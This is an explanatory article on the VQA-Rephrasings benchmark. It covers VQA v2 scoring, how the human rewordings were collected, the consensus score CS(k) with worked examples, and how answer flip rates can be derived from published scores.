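# Human-written rephrasings of visual questions and how often they change a model's answer

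## Visual question answering and how its answers are scored

In visual question answering (VQA), a program receives an image and a question about it in ordinary language, and has to produce a short answer. In *VQA*, Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015) defined the open-ended form of the task and collected a large dataset for it. They named intelligence analysts and people with impaired sight as likely users. Most answers are a single word and a computer can check them, so the task also gave researchers a clear measure of progress.

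*The Wisdom of MaSSeS* (Jolly, Pezzelle and colleagues, 2018) discusses a typical case, a photograph with the question "How is the veggies being cut?" [sic]. Of the ten people who answered, four wrote "diced", two "cubed", two "squares", one "with knife", and one something else. Because there is no single right answer, a scoring rule has to specify how much credit a program gets for "cubed".

The same question can also be worded in different ways. Someone else might have written "How were the vegetables cut?", and a person looking at the photograph would probably give the same answer. *Cycle-Consistency for Robust Visual Question Answering* (Shah, Chen and colleagues, 2019) introduced VQA-Rephrasings, a dataset of human rewordings for measuring how well programs cope with such changes. Its images, original questions and answer labels come from an older dataset, VQA v2.

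### VQA v2

The photographs in VQA v2 come from MS COCO (Microsoft Common Objects in Context), a collection of scenes with several objects. For the first version of the dataset, Agrawal and colleagues paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to write three questions per image. The instructions asked for questions that any human could easily answer from the picture but that would stump a smart robot able to name objects and places. Ten other workers then answered each question in a brief phrase.

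Models did well on these questions partly by guessing. In *Making the V in VQA Matter*, Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) found that "tennis" was the right answer to 41% of the questions beginning "What sport is". A program that answered "yes" to every question beginning "Do you see a" would score 87% on them without using the image. They built VQA v2 to address this. For each question, they showed a worker 24 images similar to the original and asked for one on which the question still made sense but the old answer was wrong. Ten new workers then answered the question for the chosen image.

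The new images only partly fixed the problem. Workers found no suitable image for 22% of the questions, and in about 9% of cases the most common new answer was the same as the old one. A model given only the question still scored 43% on the new data, compared with 59% for the best model tested with both the question and the image. But most questions now had two similar images with different answers, which made guessing from the words much less successful. Because these pairs change only the image, they do not test what happens when the question is reworded and the image stays the same.

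The VQA project's release notes give the size of each part:

| Split | Images | Questions | Public answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 82,783 | 443,757 | 4,437,570 |
| Validation | 40,504 | 214,354 | 2,143,540 |
| Test | 81,434 | 447,793 | none |

The organisers do not release the test answers. Researchers upload their predictions to a server that scores them, and they are allowed only a limited number of submissions. *MUTAN* (Ben-younes, Cadene and colleagues, 2017) mentions a maximum of five full submissions on the main test split of the first version. An evaluation that requires knowing which answers count as correct for each question therefore cannot use the test set. The training questions have public labels, but models have already learned from them, so such an evaluation has to use the validation set.

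Competition entries were usually trained on the validation questions too, since more data helps, but this made them unsuitable for testing on those questions. Shah and colleagues therefore trained on the training split alone whenever they tested on validation data. They list BAN, a 2018 model, at 66.04% on the validation set after training on the training split alone, and at 69.64% on test-dev, a portion of the test set, after training on both splits. These figures are not directly comparable because both the test questions and the training data differ.

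### VQA accuracy

The usual score for a single answer depends on how many annotators gave that answer:

$$\text{accuracy} = \min\left(\frac{\text{matching annotators}}{3},\ 1\right)$$

The official code does not apply this formula to all ten annotators at once. It leaves out each annotator in turn, applies the formula to the remaining nine, and averages the ten results. According to VQA's *Results Format Overview*, the purpose is consistency with the accuracies reported for humans. (A person who is one of the ten can only be compared with the other nine.)

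Suppose that $m$ of the ten annotators gave the model's answer. Then $m$ of the sets of nine lack one matching annotator, and the other $10-m$ sets contain them all, so the average is

$$\frac{1}{10}\left[m\cdot\min\left(\frac{m-1}{3},1\right)+(10-m)\cdot\min\left(\frac{m}{3},1\right)\right]$$

In the vegetable example, a model that answers "with knife" matches one annotator. The set without that annotator gives 0 and the other nine sets give 1/3 each, so the average is 0.3. "Cubed" matches two annotators, so two sets give 1/3, eight give 2/3, and the average is 0.6. "Diced" matches four, so every set has at least three matches and gives 1, for an average of 1.0. An answer with three matches would average 0.9, although the short formula alone would give it full marks.

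The scoring code puts answers in lower case, turns number words into digits, and removes articles and most punctuation, then checks for an exact match. Synonyms such as "happy" and "joyful" therefore count as different answers. Agrawal and colleagues considered softer measures based on word similarity but rejected them because they tend to group words such as "left" and "right", which should count as different answers.

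Humans also score below 100% by this standard. On the first version of the dataset, they scored 83.30% overall, 95.77% on yes/no questions and 72.67% on questions whose answers were neither yes/no nor a number. Jolly and colleagues report that all ten annotators agreed on just 33% of the validation questions in VQA v2. On the rest, at least two different answers earn some credit. They object in particular that a model can get full marks for answering "yes" when most annotators said "no", since four votes are enough. They propose comparing each answer with the most frequent one instead. Shah and colleagues kept the older measure for VQA-Rephrasings.

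### How a model of 2018 arrived at an answer

*Pythia v0.1* (Jiang, Natarajan and colleagues, 2018) observed that most VQA models of the time shared one design. A question encoder turned the words into numbers, another component did the same for the image, a third combined the two, and a classifier chose the answer. *Tips and Tricks for Visual Question Answering* (Teney, Anderson and colleagues, 2017) described one such model in detail. That model won the 2017 VQA Challenge, an annual competition, and several later models are modifications of it.

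The question encoder splits the question into words and drops any after the fourteenth, which affects only about 0.25% of questions. It then looks up a vector of 300 numbers for each word. These vectors start as those in GloVe, a public set computed from a large body of text, and training adjusts them. A gated recurrent unit (GRU), a network that takes in the words one by one and updates an internal state, condenses the sequence into a single vector $q$ of 512 numbers. The rest of the model receives the question only as $q$.

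An object detector called Faster R-CNN marks regions of the image that appear to contain something, about 60 per image on average and at most 100. Each region $i$ gets a vector $v_i$ of 2,048 numbers. The detector stays fixed while the rest of the model trains, so researchers can compute the region vectors once and store them.

The next step is attention, which here means a set of weights over the regions that depends on the question:

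$$a_i = w_a f_a([v_i, q]), \qquad \alpha = \mathrm{softmax}(a), \qquad \hat{v} = \sum_i \alpha_i v_i$$

A small learned network $f_a$, followed by learned weights $w_a$, takes a region and the question and gives a relevance score $a_i$. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and $\hat{v}$ is the weighted sum of the region vectors. *Bottom-Up and Top-Down Attention for Image Captioning and Visual Question Answering* (Anderson, He and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with the question "What room are they in?" The model put its main weight on the stovetop and answered "kitchen". The paper's title calls finding regions "bottom-up", because it depends on the image alone, and weighting them by the question "top-down". *A Comprehensive Survey on Visual Question Answering Datasets and Algorithms* (2024) likens the bottom-up stage to noting all the prominent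 objects in a picture.

The model passes the question vector and the image vector through one more learned layer each, then multiplies the results element by element. The classifier uses the product to score 3,129 candidate answers, and the model outputs the one with the highest score. The candidates are all the answers that occur more than eight times among the correct answers in the training set. Such a model can only choose from this list, which contains no correct answer for about 7% of the training questions.

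Two wordings of a question about the same image use identical region vectors, so any difference in the answer must come from $q$, which affects both the attention weights and the final multiplication.

Four models of this generation recur in the work on rephrasings.

- MUTAN concentrates on the step that combines question and image. If every number in one vector could interact with every number in the other, the model would need about 10 billion parameters. Ben-younes and colleagues used a Tucker decomposition, which replaces the one huge table of weights with three matrices and a much smaller table. MUTAN divides the image into a 14 × 14 grid instead of detecting objects, chooses among 2,000 answers, and starts its question encoder from Skip-thought, a model already trained to represent whole sentences.
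- BUTD (Bottom-Up Top-Down) is the model of Anderson and colleagues, with the design just described. An ensemble of 30 copies reached 70.3% on the test set in 2017.
- Pythia is a reworked BUTD with a different training schedule, a newer object detector and extra training data. Jiang and colleagues raised the accuracy of a single model from 65.67% to 70.24%, and an ensemble of 30 varied models reached 72.27%. Pythia was the basis of the winning entry in 2018.
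- BAN, from Kim, Jun and Zhang (2018), in *Bilinear Attention Networks*, computes an attention weight for every pair of question word and image region, where BUTD has one weight per region. It therefore keeps the output of the GRU at each word and not just the final state.

In all four, the layers that join language to vision learn mainly from VQA questions. Pretrained transformers changed this in 2019. A transformer is a network in which each element of a sequence can draw on all the others, and pretraining here means a first round of training on general image and text data. *LXMERT* (2019) introduced a model with three transformer encoders. According to *Interpretable Neural Computation for Real-World Compositional Visual Question Answering* (2020), one encodes the objects in the image, another encodes the words, and the third relates words and objects to each other. *UNITER* (2019) instead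 uses a single transformer to process words and image regions together. In both models, the representation of a word can depend on the image, whereas the GRU in BUTD encodes the question with no information about the image.

### Average accuracy and agreement between wordings

Researchers usually report VQA accuracy as an average over all the questions in a split. VQA v2 was not built to supply several wordings of a question for one image, so the average is not based on matched pairs of wordings. The training objective that Teney and colleagues give is also a sum over single questions, with no term that compares the answers to two wordings.

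Comparing a model's average score on the original questions with its average on reworded ones does not show how often rewording changes whether an answer earns credit. Suppose a model earns credit on 60 of 100 questions in their first wording and on 60 of the same 100 in a second wording. It may have succeeded on the same 60 questions both times, or it may have failed, in the second wording, on 40 of those it got right in the first. If the shares of credited answers are $p$ and $r$, the share of questions credited under both wordings can lie anywhere from $\max(0,\ p+r-1)$ to $\min(p,\ r)$, or from 20% to 60% in this example. Narrowing that range requires a record of which answers belong to the same question.

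A model can also give different answers to two wordings of a question and get the same score. Shah and colleagues show an image for which one model gave four different answers to four wordings of "What is in the basket?": "banana", "remote", "paper" and "pizza". An answer that no annotator gave scores 0, so switching from one such answer to another does not change the score. Similarly, if six annotators said "no" and four said "yes", a model can answer "no" to one wording and "yes" to the next, and score 1.0 both times.

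## How the rephrasings were written and checked

When Shah and colleagues built VQA-Rephrasings, they knew of no earlier work that had tested VQA models on reworded questions. Other studies of robustness had altered the images or made the common answers differ between training and testing. The researchers thought so few models handled rewording well partly because there was no benchmark for it.

The original questions come from the validation split of VQA v2, whose answers are public. The split has about 5.3 questions for each of its 40,504 images, and one was drawn at random per image, or roughly 19% of the total. Annotators then wrote three rephrasings of each sampled question, 121,512 in all. With the originals, the dataset has 162,016 questions in 40,504 groups of four.

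Each image supplies only one question, so no two groups share an image, and a model that misreads one image can lose credit in only one group. The draw also split up most of the pairs that Goyal and colleagues built into VQA v2, in which the same question has different answers for two similar images. Both halves of a pair are in the sample only if the draw picked that question for both images, and at 5.3 questions per image the chance of that is about 1 in 28. VQA-Rephrasings therefore has few cases for checking whether a model also changes its answer when the correct answer changes with the image.

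### The writing task

The writers worked in a simple web form, which Shah and colleagues reproduce in the supplement to their paper. The form showed a question, its answer, and a note that there was an image but it was not shown. The writer had to reword the question in three ways without changing its meaning, so that the answer would stay the same.

VQA v2 has ten answers per question, but the form showed only one. Shah and colleagues call it the true answer and do not explain how they chose it. It was probably the most frequent of the ten, which the VQA v2 annotation files store in a separate field. The answer helps a writer who cannot see the picture work out what the question is about, but it does not show whether a synonym fits the scene. This is one reason for later doubts about whether the rephrasings changed the meaning.

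The form's suggestions were to make the question more concise, replace common words with synonyms, or change the word order. Writers could also imagine how they would have asked the question themselves and use that as one of the three rephrasings. There was also a note to consider shorter versions, not only longer ones.

Three examples showed what to avoid. All are failed rewordings of "What color are the plastic utensils?", with the answer "White".

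| Invalid rephrasing | Reason |
|---|---|
| "Do you think the plastic utensils are white in color?" | The answer would be yes or no, where the original asks for a colour |
| "Plastic utensils, what color?" | It is ungrammatical |
| "What color are the utensils?" | It leaves out that the question is about the plastic ones |

The yes/no version fails even though anyone who can answer it also knows the colour. VQA accuracy depends on an exact match, so a model that correctly answered "yes" would score 0 if every annotator had written "white". The rule also requires more than keeping the answer the same. If every utensil in the photograph is white, the version without "plastic" has the same answer as the original, but it fails because it asks about a different set of objects.

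The form also listed the grounds on which Shah and colleagues would reject a submission. A writer was not allowed to:

- submit an ungrammatical or otherwise invalid rewording
- answer the question
- enter the same rewording twice
- return the original unchanged
- make only a very small change to the wording
- leave a box empty
- use exactly the same method of rewording each time.

Several of these rules ensure that the rephrasings vary. Without them, a writer could have kept the meaning by putting "Can you tell me" in front of every question or replacing one word each time. Each of the three text boxes repeated the question and the expected answer, with a reminder in capitals not to answer, presumably because some people had typed an answer instead of a question.

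Before settling on this form, Shah and colleagues compared four versions of it on 50 questions. One showed both valid and invalid examples with explanations, one showed only valid examples, one showed only invalid examples, and one showed none. They read the results themselves and judged that the version with only invalid examples produced the best rephrasings. They give no figures for the difference and do not explain it. Perhaps writers tend to copy a good example, which would make the rephrasings more alike. The published form still has a sentence introducing two valid examples, but none follow, so that sentence is probably left over from another version.

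### The check

In the next stage, annotators compared each rephrasing with its original. They marked it invalid if its grammar was wrong or if the two questions had different intents, so that a plausible answer to one would differ from a plausible answer to the other. The invalid examples shown to the writers had these same faults. Shah and colleagues explain in their preprint that they showed those examples to keep the number of invalid rephrasings low.

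The annotators marked 1,320 of the 121,512 rephrasings (about 1.1%) as invalid. These went back for rewriting, so every group still has exactly three rephrasings.

Such a low share could mean that the writers followed the instructions well or that the check was lenient. Shah and colleagues do not report how many people judged each rephrasing, how often the judges agreed, or whether anyone checked the 1,320 replacements. Some errors got through, such as "What does the orange words read?", an example in the supplement that breaks the rule on grammar.

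### What the groups look like

The paper and its supplement print more than two dozen complete groups. Here are four of them, one in each column:

| | Ducks | Climate | Midnight | Parking meters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Are all the ducks swimming? | Is this in a cold climate? | How many more hours until midnight? | How many parking meters do you see? |
| Rephrasing | Is every duck swimming? | Is the climate here cold? | Midnight is in how many hours? | Do you know how many parking meters are there? |
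| Rephrasing | Is each duck swimming? | Is a cold climate shown here? | What's the number of hours until midnight? | What number of parking meters are seen in the photo. |
| Rephrasing | Are all of the ducks on the water swimming? | Is the climate here frigid? | How many hours to go until it's midnight? | What is the quantity of parking meters present? |

These rephrasings clearly use the methods that the form suggested. "Is every duck swimming?" is shorter than its original, "frigid" is a synonym, and "Midnight is in how many hours?" changes the word order. Most of the changes are small, and a person would hardly notice some of them in conversation. "Do you know how many parking meters are there?" is a less certain case because its literal answer is yes or no.

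On average the questions in VQA-Rephrasings have 7.15 words, against 6.32 in VQA v2. Shah and colleagues call this slightly higher. They do not specify whether the 7.15 covers the rephrasings alone or all four questions in each group. If it includes the originals, and these are about as long as other VQA v2 questions, the rephrasings alone average

$$\frac{4 \times 7.15 - 6.32}{3} \approx 7.43$$

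words, which is about 1.1 more than the originals.

The 22 groups in the supplement show the same tendency. Of their 66 rephrasings, 39 have more words than the original, 14 have the same number and 13 have fewer. The originals average 5.9 words and the rephrasings 7.0. Shah and colleagues selected these groups as illustrations, so the counts are only a rough guide to the whole dataset, but they suggest that people usually lengthened the question despite the note about shorter versions. None of the 66 has more than ten words, so a question encoder that drops everything after the fourteenth word, like the one Teney and colleagues described, would process all of them in full. Length could still affect the answer in other ways.

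Shah and colleagues also compared how often each part of speech occurs in the two datasets and found similar distributions. They conclude that the writers did not simply add adjectives and adverbs to the original questions. The comparison supports this conclusion, but it does not measure how much each rephrasing differs from its original, since only rearranging the words would leave the distribution unchanged.

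Models can often guess an answer from a question's opening words, so it matters whether a rephrasing keeps them. In the 22 groups, 38 of the 66 rephrasings start with the same word as the original, and 28 start with a different one. For example, "How high is the plane in the sky?" becomes "What altitude is the plane flying at?" A model that relies on typical answers to "How high" questions can't use that cue with the second wording.

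### Files and answer labels

The files follow the format of VQA v2, so researchers can run an existing model on the rephrasings with few changes to their code. On the project page, Shah and colleagues list five fields for each question:

| Field | Content | In VQA v2 question records |
|---|---|---|
| `question_id` | Number that identifies the question | Yes |
| `image_id` | Number that identifies the image | Yes |
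| `question` | The wording itself | Yes |
| `coco_split` | The part of MS COCO that the image comes from | No |
| `rephrasing_of` | The `question_id` of the original | No |

A program can use the last field to assemble a group by collecting the three records in which that field contains the original question's number. The project page spells the field's name "rephrasing_of" in the description and "rephrasring_of" in the list of fields. A script that uses the wrong spelling will not find the field, so it helps to check the downloaded file first.

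VQA v2 keeps its answers in a separate file. According to the VQA download page, each entry has the question's number, its ten answers, each annotator's confidence, the most frequent answer, and labels for question type and answer type. Shah and colleagues reused the original question's answers for each rephrasing, so "Is the climate here frigid?" has the same answers as "Is this in a cold climate?". They could do this because the writing task required the answer to stay the same, and they did not have to collect over 1.2 million new answers, at ten per rephrasing. However, the reused answers may be wrong if a rephrasing differs in meaning from the original. Kant, Moudgil and colleagues (2020) make the same assumption in *Contrast and Classify*, where they define paraphrases as questions that share an answer for a given image.

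VQA assigns a question's type from its first few words, which often differ between an original and its rephrasings, so question types need more care than answers. Anyone comparing results by question type has to decide whether to use the original's type for the whole group or assign one to each wording separately.

The original questions and the rephrasings also differ slightly in how clean the text is. The VQA organisers ran a spelling corrector over their questions and made each one start with a capital letter and end with a question mark. Shah and colleagues do not mention doing this for the rephrasings, and one of the parking-meter questions ends in a full stop.

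### A test set only

Shah and colleagues used VQA-Rephrasings "purely for evaluation purposes". The models they tested on it had also not been trained on the original questions, which belong to the validation split.

Shah and colleagues considered human rephrasings too expensive to use as training material. Three for each of the 443,757 training questions would come to 1.33 million, eleven times the number they collected. For training they instead used a program that generates questions from an image and an answer, and it made many mistakes. When they trained BUTD on everything the program produced, its accuracy on the VQA v2 validation set fell from 65.38% to 60.84%. When they filtered out unsuitable questions, it reached 65.53%. They attribute the fall to generated questions that were not valid rephrasings. A test set containing such questions would penalise a model for changing its answer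 when the meaning of the question had changed.

Kant and colleagues also trained on machine-made rephrasings and used the human ones to measure whether the training had worked. They translated each question into another language and back, which gave 27 different rewordings per question. A second program scored how close each rewording was in meaning to the original, with 1 as the closest. The average score was 0.88, and they chose three at random from those that scored at least 0.95. No person checked the results.

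## How the consensus score is calculated

Shah and colleagues introduced the consensus score, CS(k), to measure whether a model answers every wording of the same question correctly. VQA accuracy can't show this because it scores each answer separately. For each group of wordings, CS(k) takes the share of all k-question subsets in which every answer is right, then averages these shares over groups. An answer counts as right if its VQA accuracy is above zero, which means at least one of the ten annotators gave it.

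### The formula

For one group of questions $Q$, the score is

$$CS(k)=\sum_{Q'\subset Q,\ |Q'|=k}\frac{S(Q')}{{}^{n}C_{k}}$$

$$S(Q')=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \theta(q)>0 \text{ for every } q\in Q'\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

- $n$ is the number of questions in the group, and $k$ is the number in each subset.
- $Q'$ is a subset of $k$ questions. The sum runs over all such subsets.
- $\theta(q)$ is the VQA accuracy of the model's answer to question $q$.
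- $S(Q')$ is 1 if every answer in the subset is right, and 0 if even one is wrong.
- ${}^{n}C_{k}$ is the number of ways to choose $k$ questions from $n$.

In this score, $n$ is 4 because a group contains the original question and its three rephrasings. Shah and colleagues describe a group as "n rephrasings", but they count the original too, since CS(4) requires right answers to the original and all its rephrasings. A group therefore has four subsets of one question, six pairs, four triples and one subset of all four.

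The calculation goes as follows:

1. Run the model on all four wordings with the same image.
2. Compute the VQA accuracy of each answer from the ten labels of the original question, and mark the answer right if the result is above zero.
3. Count the subsets of size $k$ in which all the answers are right.
4. Divide by the number of subsets of size $k$.
5. Average the results over all 40,504 groups.

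Steps 3 and 4 have a shortcut. If $c$ of the $n$ answers are right, a subset passes only when all its members are among those $c$, so

$$CS(k)=\frac{{}^{c}C_{k}}{{}^{n}C_{k}}$$

and the score is 0 when $c$ is less than $k$. A group of four has only five possible outcomes:

| Right answers | CS(1) | CS(2) | CS(3) | CS(4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 0 | 0 |
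| 3 | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The calculation treats the original question the same as its rephrasings, so a model that fails only on the original gets the same score as one that fails only on a single rephrasing.

### A worked example

If the question about the photograph of cut vegetables had three rephrasings, a model might answer the four wordings with (A) "diced", (B) "cubed", (C) "with knife" and (D) a word that no annotator wrote. The VQA accuracies would be 1, 0.6, 0.3 and 0, so the first three answers would count as right and the last as wrong.

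| k | Number of subsets | Subsets with only right answers | CS(k) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | A, B, C | 3/4 |
| 2 | 6 | AB, AC, BC | 1/2 |
| 3 | 4 | ABC | 1/4 |
| 4 | 1 | none | 0 |

The mean VQA accuracy of the same four answers is (1 + 0.6 + 0.3 + 0) / 4 = 0.475. This is lower than the CS(1) of 0.75 because CS(k) gives "with knife" the same full credit as "diced", while VQA accuracy gives it 0.3. For the same set of questions, CS(1) is never lower than the mean VQA accuracy. CS(1) is therefore the natural baseline for CS(4), since both use the same definition of a right answer. Subtracting CS(4) from VQA accuracy would mix two scales.

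In a later paper, Kant and colleagues print the formula correctly but write that CS(k) is zero for a group when the model answers "at least k questions correctly". It is actually zero when the model answers fewer than k correctly. In the example, which has three right answers, their wording would make CS(1), CS(2) and CS(3) zero, when only CS(4) is. The error appears in both the preprint and the version published in 2021 at ICCV, a computer vision conference.

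### How the four scores are related

The score never rises as k increases, because the values in each row of the table of outcomes fall or stay the same from left to right, and so does their average over many groups. CS(4) equals CS(1) only if the model gets all four answers right or all four wrong in every group. A program that answers "yes" to everything meets this condition, because the four questions in a group share the same labels. A small gap between CS(1) and CS(4) therefore doesn't show that a model is good.

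CS(1) also sets a minimum for CS(4). A group that is not entirely right has at most three right answers out of four, which gives

$$\max(0,\ 4\,CS(1)-3)\ \le\ CS(4)\ \le\ CS(1)$$

If CS(1) is 0.6, CS(4) can be anything from 0 to 0.6. If CS(1) is 0.9, CS(4) must be at least 0.6. Shah and colleagues conclude that a model with higher scores at high values of k is more robust to changes in wording. But a model can also raise its CS(4) just by getting more questions right.

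Suppose one model has a CS(1) of 0.5 and a CS(4) of 0.4, and another has 0.7 and 0.42. Dividing CS(4) by CS(1) gives the chance that, if one randomly chosen answer is right, the other three answers in its group are right too. This is 80% for the first model and 60% for the second. The second model has the higher CS(4), but the first is more reliable on questions where it gets at least one wording right, so it is useful to compare models on both scores.

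If each answer were right by chance, with the same probability $p$ and independently of the others, CS(k) would be $p^k$. A CS(1) of 0.6 would then give a CS(4) of 0.6⁴, or about 0.13.

Real questions are not equally hard, and this raises CS(4) even when wording has as much influence as before. Suppose that a model has a 90% chance of answering each wording correctly for half of the groups and a 30% chance for the other half, again independently. CS(1) is still 0.6, but

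$$CS(4)=\frac{0.9^4+0.3^4}{2}\approx 0.33$$

A CS(4) above CS(1)⁴ may therefore mean only that some questions are easier than others.

Together, the four scores also reveal how many groups had each number of right answers. CS(4) is the share of groups with four. The share with exactly three is 4 × [CS(3) − CS(4)], and the share with exactly two is

$$6\,[\,CS(2)-2\,CS(3)+CS(4)\,]$$

This last formula agrees with the table of outcomes, because the expression in brackets is 1/6 in the row for two right answers and 0 in every other row. Similarly, the share of groups with exactly one right answer is 4 × [CS(1) − 3 CS(2) + 3 CS(3) − CS(4)]. The remaining groups have no right answers.

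### Right answers, not identical ones

The consensus score compares each of a model's answers with the human labels, not with the model's other answers. Its name suggests that it measures whether the answers agree with each other, and Shah and colleagues encourage this reading when they introduce it with the idea that "the answer to all rephrasings should be the same". Kant and colleagues also describe it as quantifying agreement.

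Four sets of answers to the vegetable question show the difference:

| Answers to the four wordings | All identical? | Mean VQA accuracy | CS(1) | CS(4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "diced" four times | Yes | 1.0 | 1 | 1 |
| "diced", "cubed", "squares", "with knife" | No | 0.625 | 1 | 1 |
| "diced" three times, then a wrong answer | No | 0.75 | 3/4 | 0 |
| The same wrong answer four times | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |

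The model in the second row gets a full score even though it changes its answer every time, while the model in the last row scores 0 with the same answer throughout. The third row has a higher mean accuracy than the second, but its CS(4) is 0 because one failed answer makes the whole group fail. Even four different answers that each match only one annotator would earn a CS(4) of 1, with a mean accuracy of 0.3.

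The different answers in the vegetable example are at least compatible, but accepted answers can also conflict. Kant and colleagues reproduce the VQA question "How high is the plane in the sky?", which has the accepted answers "medium", "very", "high" and "very high". (The rewordings they show with it are machine translations, not part of VQA-Rephrasings.) A model could answer "medium" to one wording and "very high" to the next, and both would count as right in the consensus score. If even one annotator dissents on a yes/no question, both "yes" and "no" are acceptable.

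Jolly and colleagues point out that annotators' answers to a question may be close in meaning or completely different, and that VQA accuracy treats these cases alike. The consensus score does the same. Accepting all the alternatives seems fair when they are just synonyms, but a high CS(4) does not establish that a model gives the same answer each time. Checking that requires comparing the answers directly, as flip rates do.

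Other evaluations report correctness separately. *Test Time Consistency* (Chou, 2026) uses four measures for vision-language models, including accuracy. Its accuracy measure, unlike VQA accuracy, tolerates small differences in wording.

### Stricter thresholds

Shah and colleagues give no reason for counting every answer above zero as right. A stricter version could require more annotators to have given the answer. VQA accuracy has only five possible values (0, 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 and 1), which leaves four possible thresholds. The table applies them to the worked example, with accuracies of 1, 0.6, 0.3 and 0:

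| Annotators needed | Minimum accuracy | CS(1) | CS(2) | CS(3) | CS(4) | Most different answers that could count as right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The last column is calculated from the total of ten annotators. For example, if at least two annotators must give an answer for it to be accepted, at most five different answers can qualify. Even under the strictest threshold, a model can switch between two answers without penalty if at least four annotators gave each one.

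A higher threshold can lower the score but never raise it. It would remove credit for an answer that a single annotator gave by mistake, but also reject some good answers. For example, "with knife" is a reasonable reply to a question about how someone is cutting vegetables, even though only one person wrote it. Requiring two annotators seems a sensible compromise, since two people are less likely to make the same mistake. Reporting the score at several thresholds would be better, because readers could see how much it depends on rare answers.

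The practical advantage of the lenient threshold is that it gives the same result with either the short formula for VQA accuracy or the official version, since any answer that scores above zero in one also does in the other. The two versions differ on whether three matches earn full marks, so anyone who requires full accuracy has to specify which one they used.

### The scoring code and the published scores

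On their project page, Shah and colleagues refer readers to "the VQA-Eval repository" for code that computes the score, but the page does not describe how the code works. The calculation is simple enough to write from the formula, but standard VQA evaluation averages over single questions, so a program for CS(k) also has to group each original question with its rephrasings.

Even without the code, it is possible to test whether the published scores fit the formula, because the share of groups with exactly two right answers can't be negative. For BAN, Shah and colleagues report 64.88%, 53.08%, 47.45% and 39.87% for CS(1) to CS(4). This gives

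$$6\times(53.08-2\times 47.45+39.87)=-11.7\%$$

which is impossible. Put another way, the score should never fall by more from one step to the next, but BAN's falls by 5.63 points between k = 2 and k = 3 and then by 7.58 points between k = 3 and k = 4.

Four of the seven models in the same table fail this test: MUTAN, BAN, the standard Pythia, and the Pythia trained with generated questions. BAN's discrepancy is far too large to come from rounding to two decimals. A different threshold would not explain it either, because the table of outcomes holds however one decides which answers are right. The code may have departed from the formula, the scores for different values of k may come from different groups or training runs, or the printed numbers may contain errors, but the published paper gives no way to tell which.

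The scores from Kant and colleagues are possible under the formula. Their appendix lists CS(1) to CS(4) for eleven versions of a later model, and none of them implies a negative share of groups. That does not prove that their code was correct. Differences of a few points between the two papers need caution, since the scores may not come from the same calculation.

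## How answer flip rates relate to consensus scores

A flip rate is the share of cases in which a model's answer changes when only the question's wording changes. Shah and colleagues report consensus scores and accuracy for VQA-Rephrasings but no flip rate. *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Vision-and-Language Pre-trained Models* (Li, Gan and Liu, 2020) counts flips on edited images but reports only accuracy for VQA-Rephrasings.

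More recent work on reworded questions does report flips, and it shows that accuracy is a poor substitute for counting them. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) covers four systems that answer questions about pathology slides. Paraphrasing the questions had no detectable effect on accuracy but changed 8–23% of the answers. For VQA-Rephrasings, we can calculate some flip rates, but not all, from the published consensus scores.

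### Three different rates

"Flip rate" can refer to any of these:

- The **text flip rate** is the share of pairs of wordings to which the model gives two different answers.
- The **right/wrong flip rate** is the share of pairs in which exactly one of the two answers is right. As in the consensus score, "right" means that at least one annotator gave the answer.
- The **group change rate** is the share of groups with any change among the four answers. It can count changes of text or changes between right and wrong. A group with both right and wrong answers is called mixed below.

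In the earlier example, a model answered four wordings of the vegetable question with "diced", "cubed", "with knife" and a word that no annotator wrote. All six pairs of answers are text flips, but only the three pairs that include the last answer are right/wrong flips. The group counts once as changed, however many of its pairs differ.

Current papers use all of these ideas under various names. *PSF-Med* (2026) reports a flip rate per paraphrase for medical models alongside their accuracy. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 language models on text-only questions and reported the share of paraphrase sets in which a model's answers get at least two different labels, such as "correct" and "incorrect". This group change rate reached 47.55% for one small model on school mathematics problems. They also compared the label of each original answer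 with the most common label across all wordings. For another small model, the two labels differed for 23% of the questions on a test of common misconceptions, but accuracy was 16.9% by either measure because gains on some questions cancelled out losses on others.

### The right/wrong flip rate

The right/wrong flip rate follows from CS(1) and CS(2) alone. Pick a group at random, then two of its four wordings in random order. The chance that the first answer is right is CS(1), and the chance that both are right is CS(2). The chance that the first is right and the second wrong is therefore CS(1) − CS(2). The reverse case is equally likely because the order is random, so

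$$\text{right/wrong flip rate}=2\,[\,CS(1)-CS(2)\,]$$

The vegetable example has a CS(1) of 3/4 and a CS(2) of 1/2, which gives 1/2, or three of the six pairs.

The formula needs scores that are possible in the first place, which rules out several of the models in Shah and colleagues' table. Kant and colleagues published a usable set for a transformer that they trained with back-translated questions and used as a baseline. Its scores from CS(1) to CS(4) are 67.58%, 60.04%, 55.53% and 52.36%. They do not report flip rates, but the formula gives

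$$2\times(67.58-60.04)=15.08\%$$

For two random wordings of the same question, this model gets both right 60.0% of the time, exactly one right 15.1% of the time, and both wrong 24.9% of the time. If one answer is right, a second wording gets a wrong answer 11.2% of the time (7.54 / 67.58). If one answer is wrong, a second wording gets a right answer 23.3% of the time (7.54 / 32.42).

These rates cover all six pairs in a group, including three that consist of two rephrasings. Calculating how often a model gets the original right and a rephrasing wrong requires the individual answers, because the consensus score treats the original like any other wording.

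### Why text flips are at least as common

All wordings in a group share the same ten labels, so the same answer earns the same credit for every wording. If one answer in a pair is right and the other wrong, the answers must therefore differ, which makes every right/wrong flip a text flip too. The transformer's text flip rate is thus at least 15.1%.

The rate of text flips may be much higher than the consensus score indicates, because the score misses two kinds of flip. A model can switch between two right answers, such as "diced" and "cubed", or between two wrong ones. Kant and colleagues describe their own model giving a singular answer to one wording and the plural to another. The scoring code treats these as different answers, but if annotators had written both forms, both would count as right.

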